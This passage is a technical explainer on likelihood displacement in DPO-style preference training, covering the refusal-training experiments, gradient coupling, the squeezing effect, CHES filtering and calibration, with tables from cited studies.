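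IPO gave qualitatively similar results, and its finite target margin didn't stop OLMo's "No" from becoming less likely. In that setting, "Yes" had risen by 0.50 on average by step 25. Most of the other falls were smaller under IPO than under DPO, but their sizes aren't comparable because Razin and colleagues had to use a learning rate ten times lower to keep IPO stable. They also set its β to 0.01, which puts the target margin at 50.

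### Refusal training that produced compliance

Razin and colleagues also ran a more worrying experiment in a less simplified setting than one-token answers. They tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. They took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour, and used 85% for training. Each model generated two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. When both answers were of the same type, a reward model ranked them.

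Since the models were already fairly cautious, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. For example, one of Llama's pairs was for a prompt requesting an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama declined to encourage women to join such a scheme in the chosen response and said it couldn't help with one in the rejected response. It offered other help in both.

After one pass of DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. When asked again for the pyramid-scheme email, Llama wrote it. The models refused less even though the refusal was the preferred response in every pair that contained one refusal and one compliant answer. Models often refuse less after being trained to be more helpful, but that was not the aim of this training.

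The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by an average of 59.2 for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama. The severity of such a fall depends on the response's length. A fall of 48 multiplies a typical token's probability by 0.85 in a 300-token answer, but by 0.15 in a 25-token refusal, which makes the model very unlikely to write that refusal again. IPO lowered the chosen log-probabilities by even more, 73.4 for Gemma and 65.9 for Llama, and also reduced refusals.

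The setting was harsh, because Razin and colleagues used small models and the largest of five learning rates at which training remained stable. They don't claim that such failures are universal, and they point out that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, where displacement may often be benign. Their experiment is still a standard example of harm. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical issue for methods like DPO and illustrates it with one of Gemma's answers from this experiment.

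Three variations on the experiment help to show what did the damage:

| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| The same, plus a supervised term on the chosen response | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on pairs from other models, always a refusal over a compliant answer | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
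| DPO on the 5% of original pairs with the least similar responses | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose, by more than with the supervised term |

The first three rows are consistent with refusals disappearing when chosen responses lose probability, but the last row is not. In that row, Gemma's chosen responses lost more than three quarters as much log-probability as in the original run, yet the model refused more. When the responses in a pair are dissimilar, usually one refuses and the other complies. Training was therefore also pushing compliance down, so the probability that the chosen refusals lost presumably went to other refusals. This meets the definition of displacement, but it is benign, and the chosen log-probability alone isn't enough to distinguish it from the harmful kind.

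When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal, refusal rates dropped as much as with the full data. Training on those pairs did not directly lower the probability of any refusal, so the drop must have been a side effect of the updates. Checking the chosen responses' likelihoods would not have explained the harm there either.

### Optimal policies can lower chosen likelihoods too

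A good policy can make chosen responses less likely, though the usual complaint about displacement assumes it would make them more likely. In the three-response example in the first section, the optimal policy made the chosen response in a pair of B and C less likely. The average likelihood of chosen responses over a whole dataset can fall too.

Suppose the data for that example are pairs of different responses drawn from the reference model, with labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. At β = 0.5, the average log ratio of the chosen responses under the optimal policy is −0.30. The average is slightly positive in pairs that include A, the best response, but −1.93 in pairs of B and C. At β = 1, the gains and losses almost cancel, so the overall average is about zero. The optimal policy therefore shows displacement at β = 0.5 and is borderline at β = 1.

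There is a general rule behind this. Over responses drawn from the reference model, the average log ratio is

average of ρ = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

which is negative as soon as the two models differ. If both responses in each pair are independent samples from the reference model, then the level s, the mean of ρ_w and ρ_l, averages −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) over fresh pairs. Since ρ_w = s + m/2, the chosen responses gain on average only if half the average margin exceeds this divergence. A policy that moves a long way will often fail that test, whether it moves to better answers or to worse ones.

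The rule also partly supports the suspicion about supervised fine-tuning. If developers fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses until it produces text just like them, the chosen responses are in effect samples from it. Their average log ratio is then −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), so any change from the reference distribution lowers their average log-probability. Real fine-tuning only approximates this, but Pang and colleagues found that the chosen log-probabilities fell more under DPO when they had first fine-tuned the model on the chosen solutions.

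Policy B in the previous section and Llama's lost refusals are still faults, but a negative average ρ_w is weak evidence of a fault unless we know something about which responses became more likely.

### When few answers are right

Displacement is most concerning for tasks with a correct answer. Most changes to a correct solution make it incorrect, so Razin and colleagues argue that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics. They interpret earlier reports that DPO harms performance on mathematics benchmarks as examples of this problem.

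Pang and colleagues provide the clearest numbers. They used GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school mathematics problems for training and a separate test set. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model wrote 30 solutions to each problem. Solutions with the right final answer became chosen responses, and the others became rejected ones. Each problem's correct set also included a human-written solution, so it was never empty. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

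| Training on the first round of solutions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen solutions only | 65.2% |
| DPO with a likelihood term on the chosen solution | 73.1% |

The chosen solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the likelihood term. The margin kept widening in both cases, so it can't account for the 11-point difference. Pang and colleagues say only that the chosen likelihoods may help to explain the difference. Their caution is fair, because the added term changes the whole course of training, and no experiment here varied the chosen likelihood while holding everything else fixed.

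Plain DPO also gained six points over the untrained model while its chosen solutions lost probability. That gain would be hard to explain if almost any displacement were catastrophic in mathematics. There are many correct ways to write out the steps to the same final answer, and some of the lost probability must have gone to those. The likelihood term seems to have greatly improved a method that was already helping.

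### Chosen likelihood and win rates

The evidence suggests the opposite for open-ended questions, which have many good answers. *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a higher likelihood for the better answer goes with better output.

Shi and colleagues trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with an extra term to keep the chosen response above its reference likelihood. They tried six values of each loss's main coefficient. One training set was UltraFeedback, a public collection in which several language models answer each prompt and GPT-4 rates the answers. The other was a private set of over 100,000 pairs. On held-out pairs, they recorded the average log-probability per token of the better and the worse answer. To measure quality, they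 gave the trained models 433 varied prompts, from coding to questions about a supplied text. A reward model scored each answer and one from a rival such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and they used the sigmoid of the difference in scores as the win probability.

Win probability was highest when the better answer's likelihood was middling, and lower when that answer had become very unlikely or had remained very likely. A curve with a squared term fitted this relationship better than a straight line, with 24% less error for the smaller model and 26% less for the larger, which is more than an extra term usually gains by itself. Wide gaps between the two answers' likelihoods didn't help either, and under DPO and IPO, the settings with excessively wide gaps lost win probability after about 1,000 steps. The average length of the outputs did not correlate significantly with the likelihood of the better answer,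 so longer answers are unlikely to explain these results.

Shi and colleagues attribute the pattern to diversity. As the better answer loses some probability, the model gives more to other reasonable continuations, and its outputs become more varied. Past a certain point, the extra probability goes to tokens that make little sense. They propose two warning signs of that point, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy of those ten, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them, first rises and then starts to fall, often at about the time that win probability peaks. With the hinge loss, the entropy keeps rising but the ten tokens' combined probability shrinks, so the model more often picks an odd token and may even switch languages mid-answer. Unlike the chosen likelihood, both measures depend on how the model distributes probability among other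 tokens, and that distribution distinguishes benign displacement from catastrophic displacement.

Shi and colleagues also tried adding a likelihood term to DPO, as Pang's group had. The term made a difference only in settings where it changed the likelihood of the chosen response, and that likelihood could still end up too high for the best results.

As expected, models that assigned a higher likelihood to the better answers in UltraFeedback also scored higher on two tests of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Shi and colleagues attribute this to better memorisation. Another possible explanation is that these models changed least during fine-tuning and so forgot least. Either way, this finding and the mathematics results both suggest that keeping the chosen response likely matters more when few answers are acceptable.

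These results are correlational. A low chosen likelihood tends to accompany a small β or a long training run, and either could affect quality in other ways. The study covers one family of models and uses a reward model to judge quality. But it does undermine the assumption that raising the chosen likelihood is always an improvement.

### Who wrote the chosen response

Whether a drop does harm also depends on where the chosen response came from. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment and in most of Pang and colleagues' pairs, the model being trained had written both responses. Such a response is one of many the model might have produced, so there is no particular reason to make its exact wording more likely. A drop in its probability does no harm if the probability moves to other answers of the same quality.

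A response from a stronger model or a skilled person, by contrast, may contain things that the trained model would rarely write. Raising the response's likelihood is one way to teach the model those things, and lowering it throws that information away. Kim and colleagues give a theoretical reason to include such responses in the data. DPO gets no direct signal about responses that never appear in a pair, so a dataset without good answers can't lead the model to them. Displacement therefore probably does the most damage with this kind of data.

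Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offer a partial test in *DPO-Shift*. They trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from other models. Plain DPO lowered the average likelihood of chosen responses on both the training data and held-out prompts. Their variant multiplies the rejected response's log ratio by a factor below 1 inside the DPO loss. A lower factor keeps the chosen response more likely but narrows the margin. Lowering the factor in steps therefore shows how quality changes as the chosen likelihood rises. GPT-4o judged quality on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored up to 10.

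| Factor on the rejected log ratio | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
| 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| 1 (plain DPO) | 6.513 | 6.875 |

The models with the highest chosen likelihoods did worst, though still better than the 5.64 and 5.88 they scored before preference training. Raising the chosen likelihood slightly sometimes helped. Yang and colleagues tried 16 variants, including some that changed the factor during training, and seven beat plain DPO on Llama and three on Qwen. The gains were around 0.2 points at most, small enough that choosing the best of 16 could account for much of them.

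Yang and colleagues also compared win rates, and their method consistently beat DPO when the factor was close to 1. But the judge received a reference answer from the dataset and instructions to consider how close each response was to it, which favours any method that keeps the dataset's answers likely.

In their results, held-out chosen responses had a perplexity of 4.5 with the factor of 0.95 and 19.0 with plain DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives each token, so that probability was about 0.22 with the factor and 0.05 without it. On MT-Bench, Llama scored slightly lower with the factor than with plain DPO, and Qwen scored the same. The chosen responses were all written by other models, and making their typical token about four times as likely made no visible difference to how well the trained model could hold a conversation.

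## Why the two likelihoods move together

A pairwise loss allows both likelihoods to fall but doesn't require it. Whether both fall depends on the model, which uses the same parameters to compute them. A step that lowers the likelihood of the rejected response also changes that of the chosen response, and the two responses are often similar enough that both likelihoods move in the same direction. This effect is called gradient coupling, or gradient entanglement in some papers. A separate effect, squeezing, moves probability towards whichever output is already most likely.

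### One DPO step

Write g_w and g_l for the gradients ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) and ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x). A small change Δθ in the parameters changes a response's log-probability by approximately the inner product of Δθ with that response's gradient. One DPO step is Δθ = a(g_w − g_l), where a is the learning rate times the gradient weight βσ(−βm). To first order, then:

change in log π_θ(y_w|x) ≈ a(‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩)

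change in log π_θ(y_l|x) ≈ a(⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²)

Here ‖g‖² is a gradient's squared length and ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is the inner product, which is large when both gradients are long and point in similar directions. The reference model is frozen, so the log ratios ρ_w and ρ_l change by the same amounts. The margin changes by a‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. A small enough DPO step on a single pair therefore never narrows that pair's margin, but the two log-probabilities can move in three ways:

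| Inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | rises | falls |
| Above ‖g_w‖² but below ‖g_l‖² | falls | falls |
| Above ‖g_l‖² but below ‖g_w‖² | rises | rises |

There is no fourth case. The inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so it can't exceed both squares.

Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. With a = 1, the chosen log-probability changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4. The margin grows by 3, so the loss improves even though the chosen response becomes less likely.

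The chosen response's likelihood falls only if the cosine of the angle between the two gradients exceeds ‖g_w‖/‖g_l‖, so the rejected response's gradient must be the longer one. In the example, the cosine is 5/(2 × 3), or 0.83, and the ratio is 0.67. If the angle were the same but both squared lengths were 4, the inner product would be 3.33 and the chosen response would gain 0.67.

Training tends to create that imbalance. The gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks towards zero as the token's probability approaches one, because the log-probability can't rise much further. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses therefore shortens g_w, and DPO tends to lengthen g_l by making the rejected response's tokens unlikely. A run can start in the first row of the table and drift into the second. That would explain why chosen likelihoods often rise briefly and then decline, although this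 could have other causes.

### Different weights on the two responses

The same calculation works for other losses. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write the descent direction of any loss on the two log-probabilities as

d_w g_w − d_l g_l

The weight d_w is the rate at which the loss falls as the chosen log-probability rises, and d_l is the rate at which the loss rises as the rejected log-probability rises. In DPO and IPO the loss depends only on the margin, so the two weights are always equal. Beyond IPO's target margin both weights are negative. This reverses the movements in the example, so the chosen response gains and the rejected one gains four times as much.

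With separate weights, the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to d_w‖g_w‖² − d_l⟨g_w, g_l⟩, and the rejected one in proportion to d_w⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − d_l‖g_l‖². When the weights and the inner product are positive, the chosen response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise if

⟨g_w, g_l⟩/‖g_w‖² ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ ‖g_l‖²/⟨g_w, g_l⟩

In the example, the lower limit is 5/4 = 1.25 and the upper limit is 9/5 = 1.8, so DPO's ratio of 1 is too low.

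| d_w | d_l | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0 | −2.75 | +2.75 |
| 1.5 | 1 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 1.8 | 1 | +2.2 | 0 | +2.2 |
| 2 | 1 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 1 | 0 | +4 | +5 | −1 |

The last row shows plain supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. It raises the likelihood of the rejected response more than that of the chosen one, which narrows the margin. A similar effect could explain why Pang's group saw incorrect mathematics solutions become almost as likely as correct ones when they trained only on the correct ones.

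Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, here 1.5, and its upper limit is 1/κ² times its lower limit, where κ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. As the gradients become parallel, κ approaches 1 and the range shrinks to a point. If the gradients have equal lengths, the range always includes 1, so DPO's equal weights fall within it.

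The original SLiC-HF loss has unequal weights if its target text is the chosen response. While the hinge is active, d_w is 1 + λ and d_l is 1. The example pair would need a λ between 0.25 and 0.8. Once the margin passes the threshold, the hinge term is zero, so d_w is λ and d_l is 0. The loss is then supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, which can't lower that response's likelihood but may also raise the rejected one's. If this brings the margin back below the threshold, as in the last row of the table, the hinge becomes active again. The later log-ratio hinge has no likelihood term, so both its weights are zero past the threshold.

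Chen and colleagues tracked these quantities in models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters. The chosen and rejected gradients typically had a positive cosine, which means coupling pulls the two likelihoods in the same direction. On the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO and IPO often lowered both likelihoods. CPO, which adds a likelihood term on the chosen response to a reference-free, DPO-like loss, sometimes overshot the range and raised both.

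The limits are the points at which each first-order change reverses sign, so matching them to the likelihood curves mainly tests whether the first-order approximation holds over real training steps. It holds well enough to make adjusting the ratio worthwhile, and several methods do this. But the limits depend on the pair and move during training, so no fixed ratio is right for a whole dataset.

### Pairs with the same words

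The earliest explanation of a large inner product was that the two responses share most of their words. Pal's group proposed that displacement occurs when the responses have a low edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Two solutions to a math problem that differ in one number are a typical case.

For example, the chosen response might be "The total is 12 apples" and the rejected response "The total is 15 apples", with each word treated as a token. The words "The total is" come after identical text in both responses, so their gradients cancel exactly. At the fourth word, the step raises the probability of "12" relative to "15", as intended.

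The problem starts at the last word, "apples", which follows "12" in the chosen response and "15" in the rejected one, so the model gives it slightly different probabilities, say 0.95 and 0.90. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's scores for all tokens is a vector with 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of predicted probabilities. The entry for "apples" is therefore 0.05 in the chosen response, where training pushes the score up, and 0.10 in the rejected one, where training pushes it down. If the model represents the two contexts almost identically, both pushes act on nearly the same parameters. Their difference lowers the score of "apples" by 0.05 times the step size, so the chosen response loses a little probability on a word that was correct in both.

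Each shared word loses only a little probability, but a long solution may have hundreds of them after the first difference. This is also the second case in the first table, because the two gradients are nearly parallel and the rejected one is larger. It is larger because the model's predictions are less confident after the wrong number. If they were equally confident after both numbers, the gradients on the shared words would cancel, and if they were more confident after the wrong one, the shared words would gain probability.

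### Pairs with similar hidden embeddings

Training on the pair "No" and "Never" still displaced "No", even though the two have no token in common, so word overlap can't be the whole explanation. Razin and colleagues looked instead at how the model represents text. At each position, the network computes a hidden embedding, a vector that summarises the text so far. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of these two vectors. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar unembeddings, because unembeddings encode some meaning.

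Razin and colleagues simplified the mathematics by treating each hidden embedding as a freely adjustable parameter, though in a real network it is the output of many shared layers. Under this assumption, a DPO step on a pair of single tokens moves the hidden embedding in the direction W_w − W_l, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. Log-probability rises most for the tokens whose unembeddings align best with that difference, and the chosen token may not be one of them.

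Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can also raise the likelihood of "Yes", as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the first coordinate of each word's unembedding represents assent, the second represents how ordinary the word is, and the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is (1, 2). This difference points partly towards assent because "Never" is the stronger denial.

| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
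|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | 0.80 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | 0.15 | +4 | +3.65 |
| Never | (−3, −1) | 0.05 | −5 | −5.35 |

These are first-order changes per unit of step size. The last column subtracts the average change in score, 0.35, because probabilities must sum to one. The chosen token loses probability, and only the token with the opposite meaning gains any. The calculation leaves out the update to the unembeddings in the same step, which favours "No", so the net result depends on which effect is larger. In OLMo-1B the effect on the hidden embedding seems to have been larger at first, since "Yes" gained sharply in the first few steps.

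For longer responses, the analysis also involves inner products between the hidden embeddings at every position of one response and every position of the other. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions at those positions. Razin and colleagues found that most coefficients were positive in practice, so they set them all to one. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the positions of the chosen and rejected responses,

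CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

This measure has the same form as the condition for the chosen response's likelihood to fall, ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_w‖² > 0, but with summed embeddings in place of gradients. Computing it therefore takes only one forward pass over the data.

Response length strongly affects the score. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so longer responses have embedding sums with larger norms. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, the score would be n_w(n_l − n_w), where n_w and n_l are the token counts of the preferred and rejected responses. This is positive exactly when the rejected response is longer. High-scoring pairs did tend to have longer rejected responses.

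Razin and colleagues tested the score on three models. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and took 512 pairs around each of five points: the lowest scores, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest scores. They then trained on each subset separately with DPO. In every model, the change in the chosen response's log-probability followed the order of the scores, from rises with low-scoring pairs to large falls with high-scoring pairs. They reported similar findings with IPO and with AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset.

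Edit distance did much worse. In almost every subset ranked by it, the chosen responses became more likely on average, and the few decreases were small. Ranking by the inner product of the two final hidden embeddings was no better. The edit distance result is good evidence against edit distance as a general predictor, but weaker evidence against Pal's account of near-identical pairs, because UltraFeedback's answers come from different models and even its closest pairs may differ in many places. Neither measure isolates length, so the test doesn't show how much of the CHES score's success comes from length alone.

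The refusal experiment, in which DPO made two chat models less likely to refuse unsafe requests, was a more practical test. Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version of the score so that filtering wouldn't favour responses of a particular length. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers mostly scored higher than pairs with one of each. Training on only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept.

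The 5% is about 18 of roughly 370 pairs. Training on them worked better than training on the full set, which suggests that most of the data was harmful, at least for these models and training settings. But the filter didn't work quite as the theory predicts, since the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability, apparently to other refusals. A simpler filter that kept only pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer might have done as well.

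### Other pairs in the batch

Real training averages the gradient over many pairs, so a chosen response also feels the updates meant for other prompts. Its log-probability changes in proportion to the sum, over every pair j in the batch, of

a_j⟨g_w, g_w⁽ʲ⁾ − g_l⁽ʲ⁾⟩

where a_j is the step size for pair j. Only one of these terms comes from the response's own pair. If its gradient resembles the other rejected responses more than the other chosen ones, the rest of the batch can outweigh that term.

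Kim and colleagues prove that, without this interference, a gradient step would raise a response's likelihood whenever it won more of its comparisons in the data than the model's implicit rewards predict. If each response appears only once in the dataset, every chosen response has won its only comparison, and the model always gives it a win probability below 1, so every chosen response should become more likely. When they trained on a whole batch, many became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to semantic correlation between responses. They had already seen a sign of this correlation after a step on one pair, when a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely even though it wasn't in the data.

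In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) show the same interference in a small image classifier. Training it on a handwritten 4 also increases its confidence that a similar-looking 9 is a 4, while its predictions for images that look quite different hardly change. Their formula for one update multiplies the error on the training example by a matrix of gradient inner products, which measures how similar two inputs are to the network. Over many updates, these small influences add up to a lasting confusion between 4s and 9s.

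### The squeezing effect

Coupling explains why the chosen response's probability can fall, but not where that probability goes. Ren and Sutherland observed that during DPO, every response they tracked became less likely, including rewordings of the chosen and rejected ones. They argue that lowering the probability of an already unlikely output moves probability to the most likely output and away from nearly all others.

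The effect comes from the softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities. Suppose a step lowers the log-probability of one rejected token by gradient descent on the scores. It lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to the token's current probability. To first order, another token j with probability p_j changes its log-probability in proportion to

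p_j + p_l − S

where p_l is the rejected token's probability and S is the sum of all the squared probabilities. Any token with a probability below S − p_l therefore loses. With four tokens and a step size of 1, the exact result is:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 0.700 | 0.823 |
| Second | 0.150 | 0.102 |
| Third | 0.100 | 0.064 |
| Rejected | 0.050 | 0.011 |

The rejected token's probability fell by only 0.039, but the most likely token's rose by 0.123. The other 0.084 came from the remaining two tokens, although the data contained no evidence against them. If the rejected token had been the one with probability 0.700, the same kind of step would have raised the probabilities of all three others.

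In Ren and Sutherland's analysis, the rejected token always loses probability, and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. The rest tend to lose more when the distribution is more peaked (higher S) and when the rejected token is less likely (lower p_l). Fine-tuned language models have very peaked distributions, and responses written by people or other models often contain tokens to which the trained model assigns low probability. Ren and Sutherland therefore expect squeezing to be worst when developers train on stored responses from elsewhere after long supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that squeezing may also be why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

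DPO's gradient weight only partly protects against squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that are already very unlikely. The loss on such a pair is small, but the gradient on the rejected response can still be disproportionately large. At β = 0.1, for example, a margin of 15 means the rejected response is about three million times less likely relative to the chosen one than it was under the reference model, yet the gradient weight is still more than a third of its starting value.

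The loss on such a pair is small, but the push on the rejected response can still be disproportionately large. At β = 0.1, for example, a margin of 15 means the rejected response is about three million times less likely relative to the chosen one than it was under the reference model, yet the gradient weight is still more than a third of its starting value.

Squeezing alone can't lower the chosen response's likelihood in the simplest case, where each response is a single token and the tokens' scores can be adjusted freely. There, the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to 1 − p_w + p_l, which is always positive. In longer responses, the upward and downward pushes occur after different text. The downward pushes can affect the chosen response only if the model represents the two contexts similarly, so squeezing needs coupling to lower the chosen response's likelihood.

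The refusal experiment also fits coupling better than squeezing. Squeezing should have been milder on pairs the models wrote themselves than on pairs from other models, but the chosen responses became less likely in the models' own pairs and more likely in the others. How similar the responses were seems to have mattered more than which model wrote them. Squeezing may still matter more in other data. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) applies the same framework to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also lowers the probability of some responses.

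*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains squeezing through the curvature of the loss. Their analysis follows the residual, which is the difference between the model's probabilities and a vector with 1 at the labelled token and 0 elsewhere. An ordinary training step shrinks the residual, fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. A step away from a rejected token makes the residual grow, fastest in those same directions.

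Luo and colleagues reproduced the squeezing effect in a three-class classifier. They trained it towards class 0 for ten rounds, to imitate supervised fine-tuning, and then trained it away from class 1. Classes 1 and 2 lost probability, and class 0 gained it. The researchers then computed each gradient at a slightly shifted point, which changes how strongly curvature affects the step. Shifting in one direction worsened the squeezing and shifting in the other reduced it, as their theory predicted.

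The curvature account is better read as a more detailed description of squeezing than as a second cause. The matrix that measures the loss's curvature in the scores also converts small changes in scores into changes in probabilities, so both accounts give the same changes to first order. Only the curvature account predicts which correction should help. In GPT-2 and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, that correction made the chosen responses more likely and stopped the most likely response from gaining probability.

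### A limit on the average log ratio

Coupling and squeezing describe individual training steps. The averaging rule from the previous section limits where training can end up, whatever path it takes. Over responses drawn from the reference model, the log ratio averages −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). This average can't be positive, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and the average of π_θ/π_ref over those responses is a sum of π_θ's probabilities, which is at most one.

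*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) concludes from this that DPO should make chosen responses less likely if the model has first had supervised fine-tuning on them. The paper's experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries is consistent with this. With supervised fine-tuning first, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell. Without it, the average implicit reward had no clear trend, and the implicit reward of chosen responses stayed above zero.

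Chosen responses can still become more likely under this limit. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves them to 0.8 and 0.2. The log ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22, even though the chosen response has become more likely. Chosen responses are the winners of comparisons, so they aren't typical samples from the reference model unless supervised fine-tuning has made them so. Even then, the limit applies to fresh samples, so a model could memorise the chosen responses in its training set, making them all more likely, while the average over new ones fell.

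The limit also does not explain how far the likelihoods fall. It only equates the average fall with the distance the policy has moved, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). A large fall in the likelihood of typical reference responses therefore means that the policy has moved a long way, but coupling and squeezing are still needed to explain why it moved there.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* adds a result about the endpoint that does cover chosen responses. The DPO loss follows from maximising reward minus a KL penalty over all responses, but exactly the same loss follows if the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under this weaker penalty, the policy can move probability to responses outside the data for free. Let r_max be the highest reward among those. Moving a little probability from a response y in the data to that best outside response changes the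 objective in proportion to

r_max − r(x, y) + β(ρ(x, y) + 1)

At the optimum this is zero, which gives

ρ(x, y) = −(r_max − r(x, y))/β − 1

If some response outside the data is at least as good as every response in it, which is likely when the data contain only two, each log ratio is at most −1, so the chosen and rejected responses both end at no more than 1/e, or 37%, of their reference probabilities. With β = 0.1 and a chosen response whose reward is 0.5 below r_max, the log ratio is −6, which leaves the response at about a quarter of one percent of its reference probability. The margins are the same as at the ordinary optimum because r_max cancels, so a DPO run that reaches the lowest possible loss could have converged to either solution.

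## What calibration means, and whether implicit rewards can be calibrated exactly

A pairwise loss doesn't fix the level of the two log ratios. *Cal-DPO* remedies this by giving each log ratio its own target, and calls the result calibration. Its targets come from a definition that sets each log ratio equal to the response's reward divided by β. This definition omits the normaliser Z(x), so some of the targets are impossible to reach. "Calibration" also has two older meanings in work on language models, and a model that is well calibrated in one sense can be badly calibrated in another.

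### Ranking responses by quality

The name SLiC comes from *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman et al., 2022). Datasets for tasks such as summarisation usually contain only one target text per input. A model trained on them learns to give plausible outputs a high likelihood, but the data doesn't show which of two plausible outputs is better. One symptom is that beam search, which looks for the most likely output, can produce worse text when it searches more widely.

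Zhao and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write several candidates for each training input. They scored each candidate by its similarity to the target text, comparing the model's own hidden representations of the two over spans of one to eight tokens. Further training then made the model assign higher probability to the more similar candidates than to the less similar ones.

They compared several losses for this step. The simplest, which SLiC-HF later adopted, requires the better candidate's log-probability to be higher by a fixed amount. Another makes the required gap proportional to the difference in similarity. With a 500-million-parameter model and four summarisation datasets, the fixed gap raised the average ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with the target, by 4.3%. The proportional gap raised it by 3.6%, so making the gap reflect the difference in quality brought no extra benefit.

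Calibration in this sense depends only on the order of the likelihoods, so halving the probability of every candidate would leave a model just as well calibrated.

### Matching confidence to accuracy

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain. For a language model, confidence usually means the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into bins B_m by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

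ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/N) × |accuracy in B_m − average confidence in B_m|

A model that is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right has an ECE of 0.2. A low ECE doesn't imply good answers. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that random guessing on four-option questions can have an ECE of zero, with 25% confidence and 25% accuracy.

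Post-training often makes models overconfident. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions in *The Alignment Paradox*. For Llama 3.1 8B, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 to 0.262. The paper's breakdown by dataset gives different figures for this pair, 0.021 to 0.031 before instruction tuning and 0.338 to 0.388 after, but the increase is large either way.

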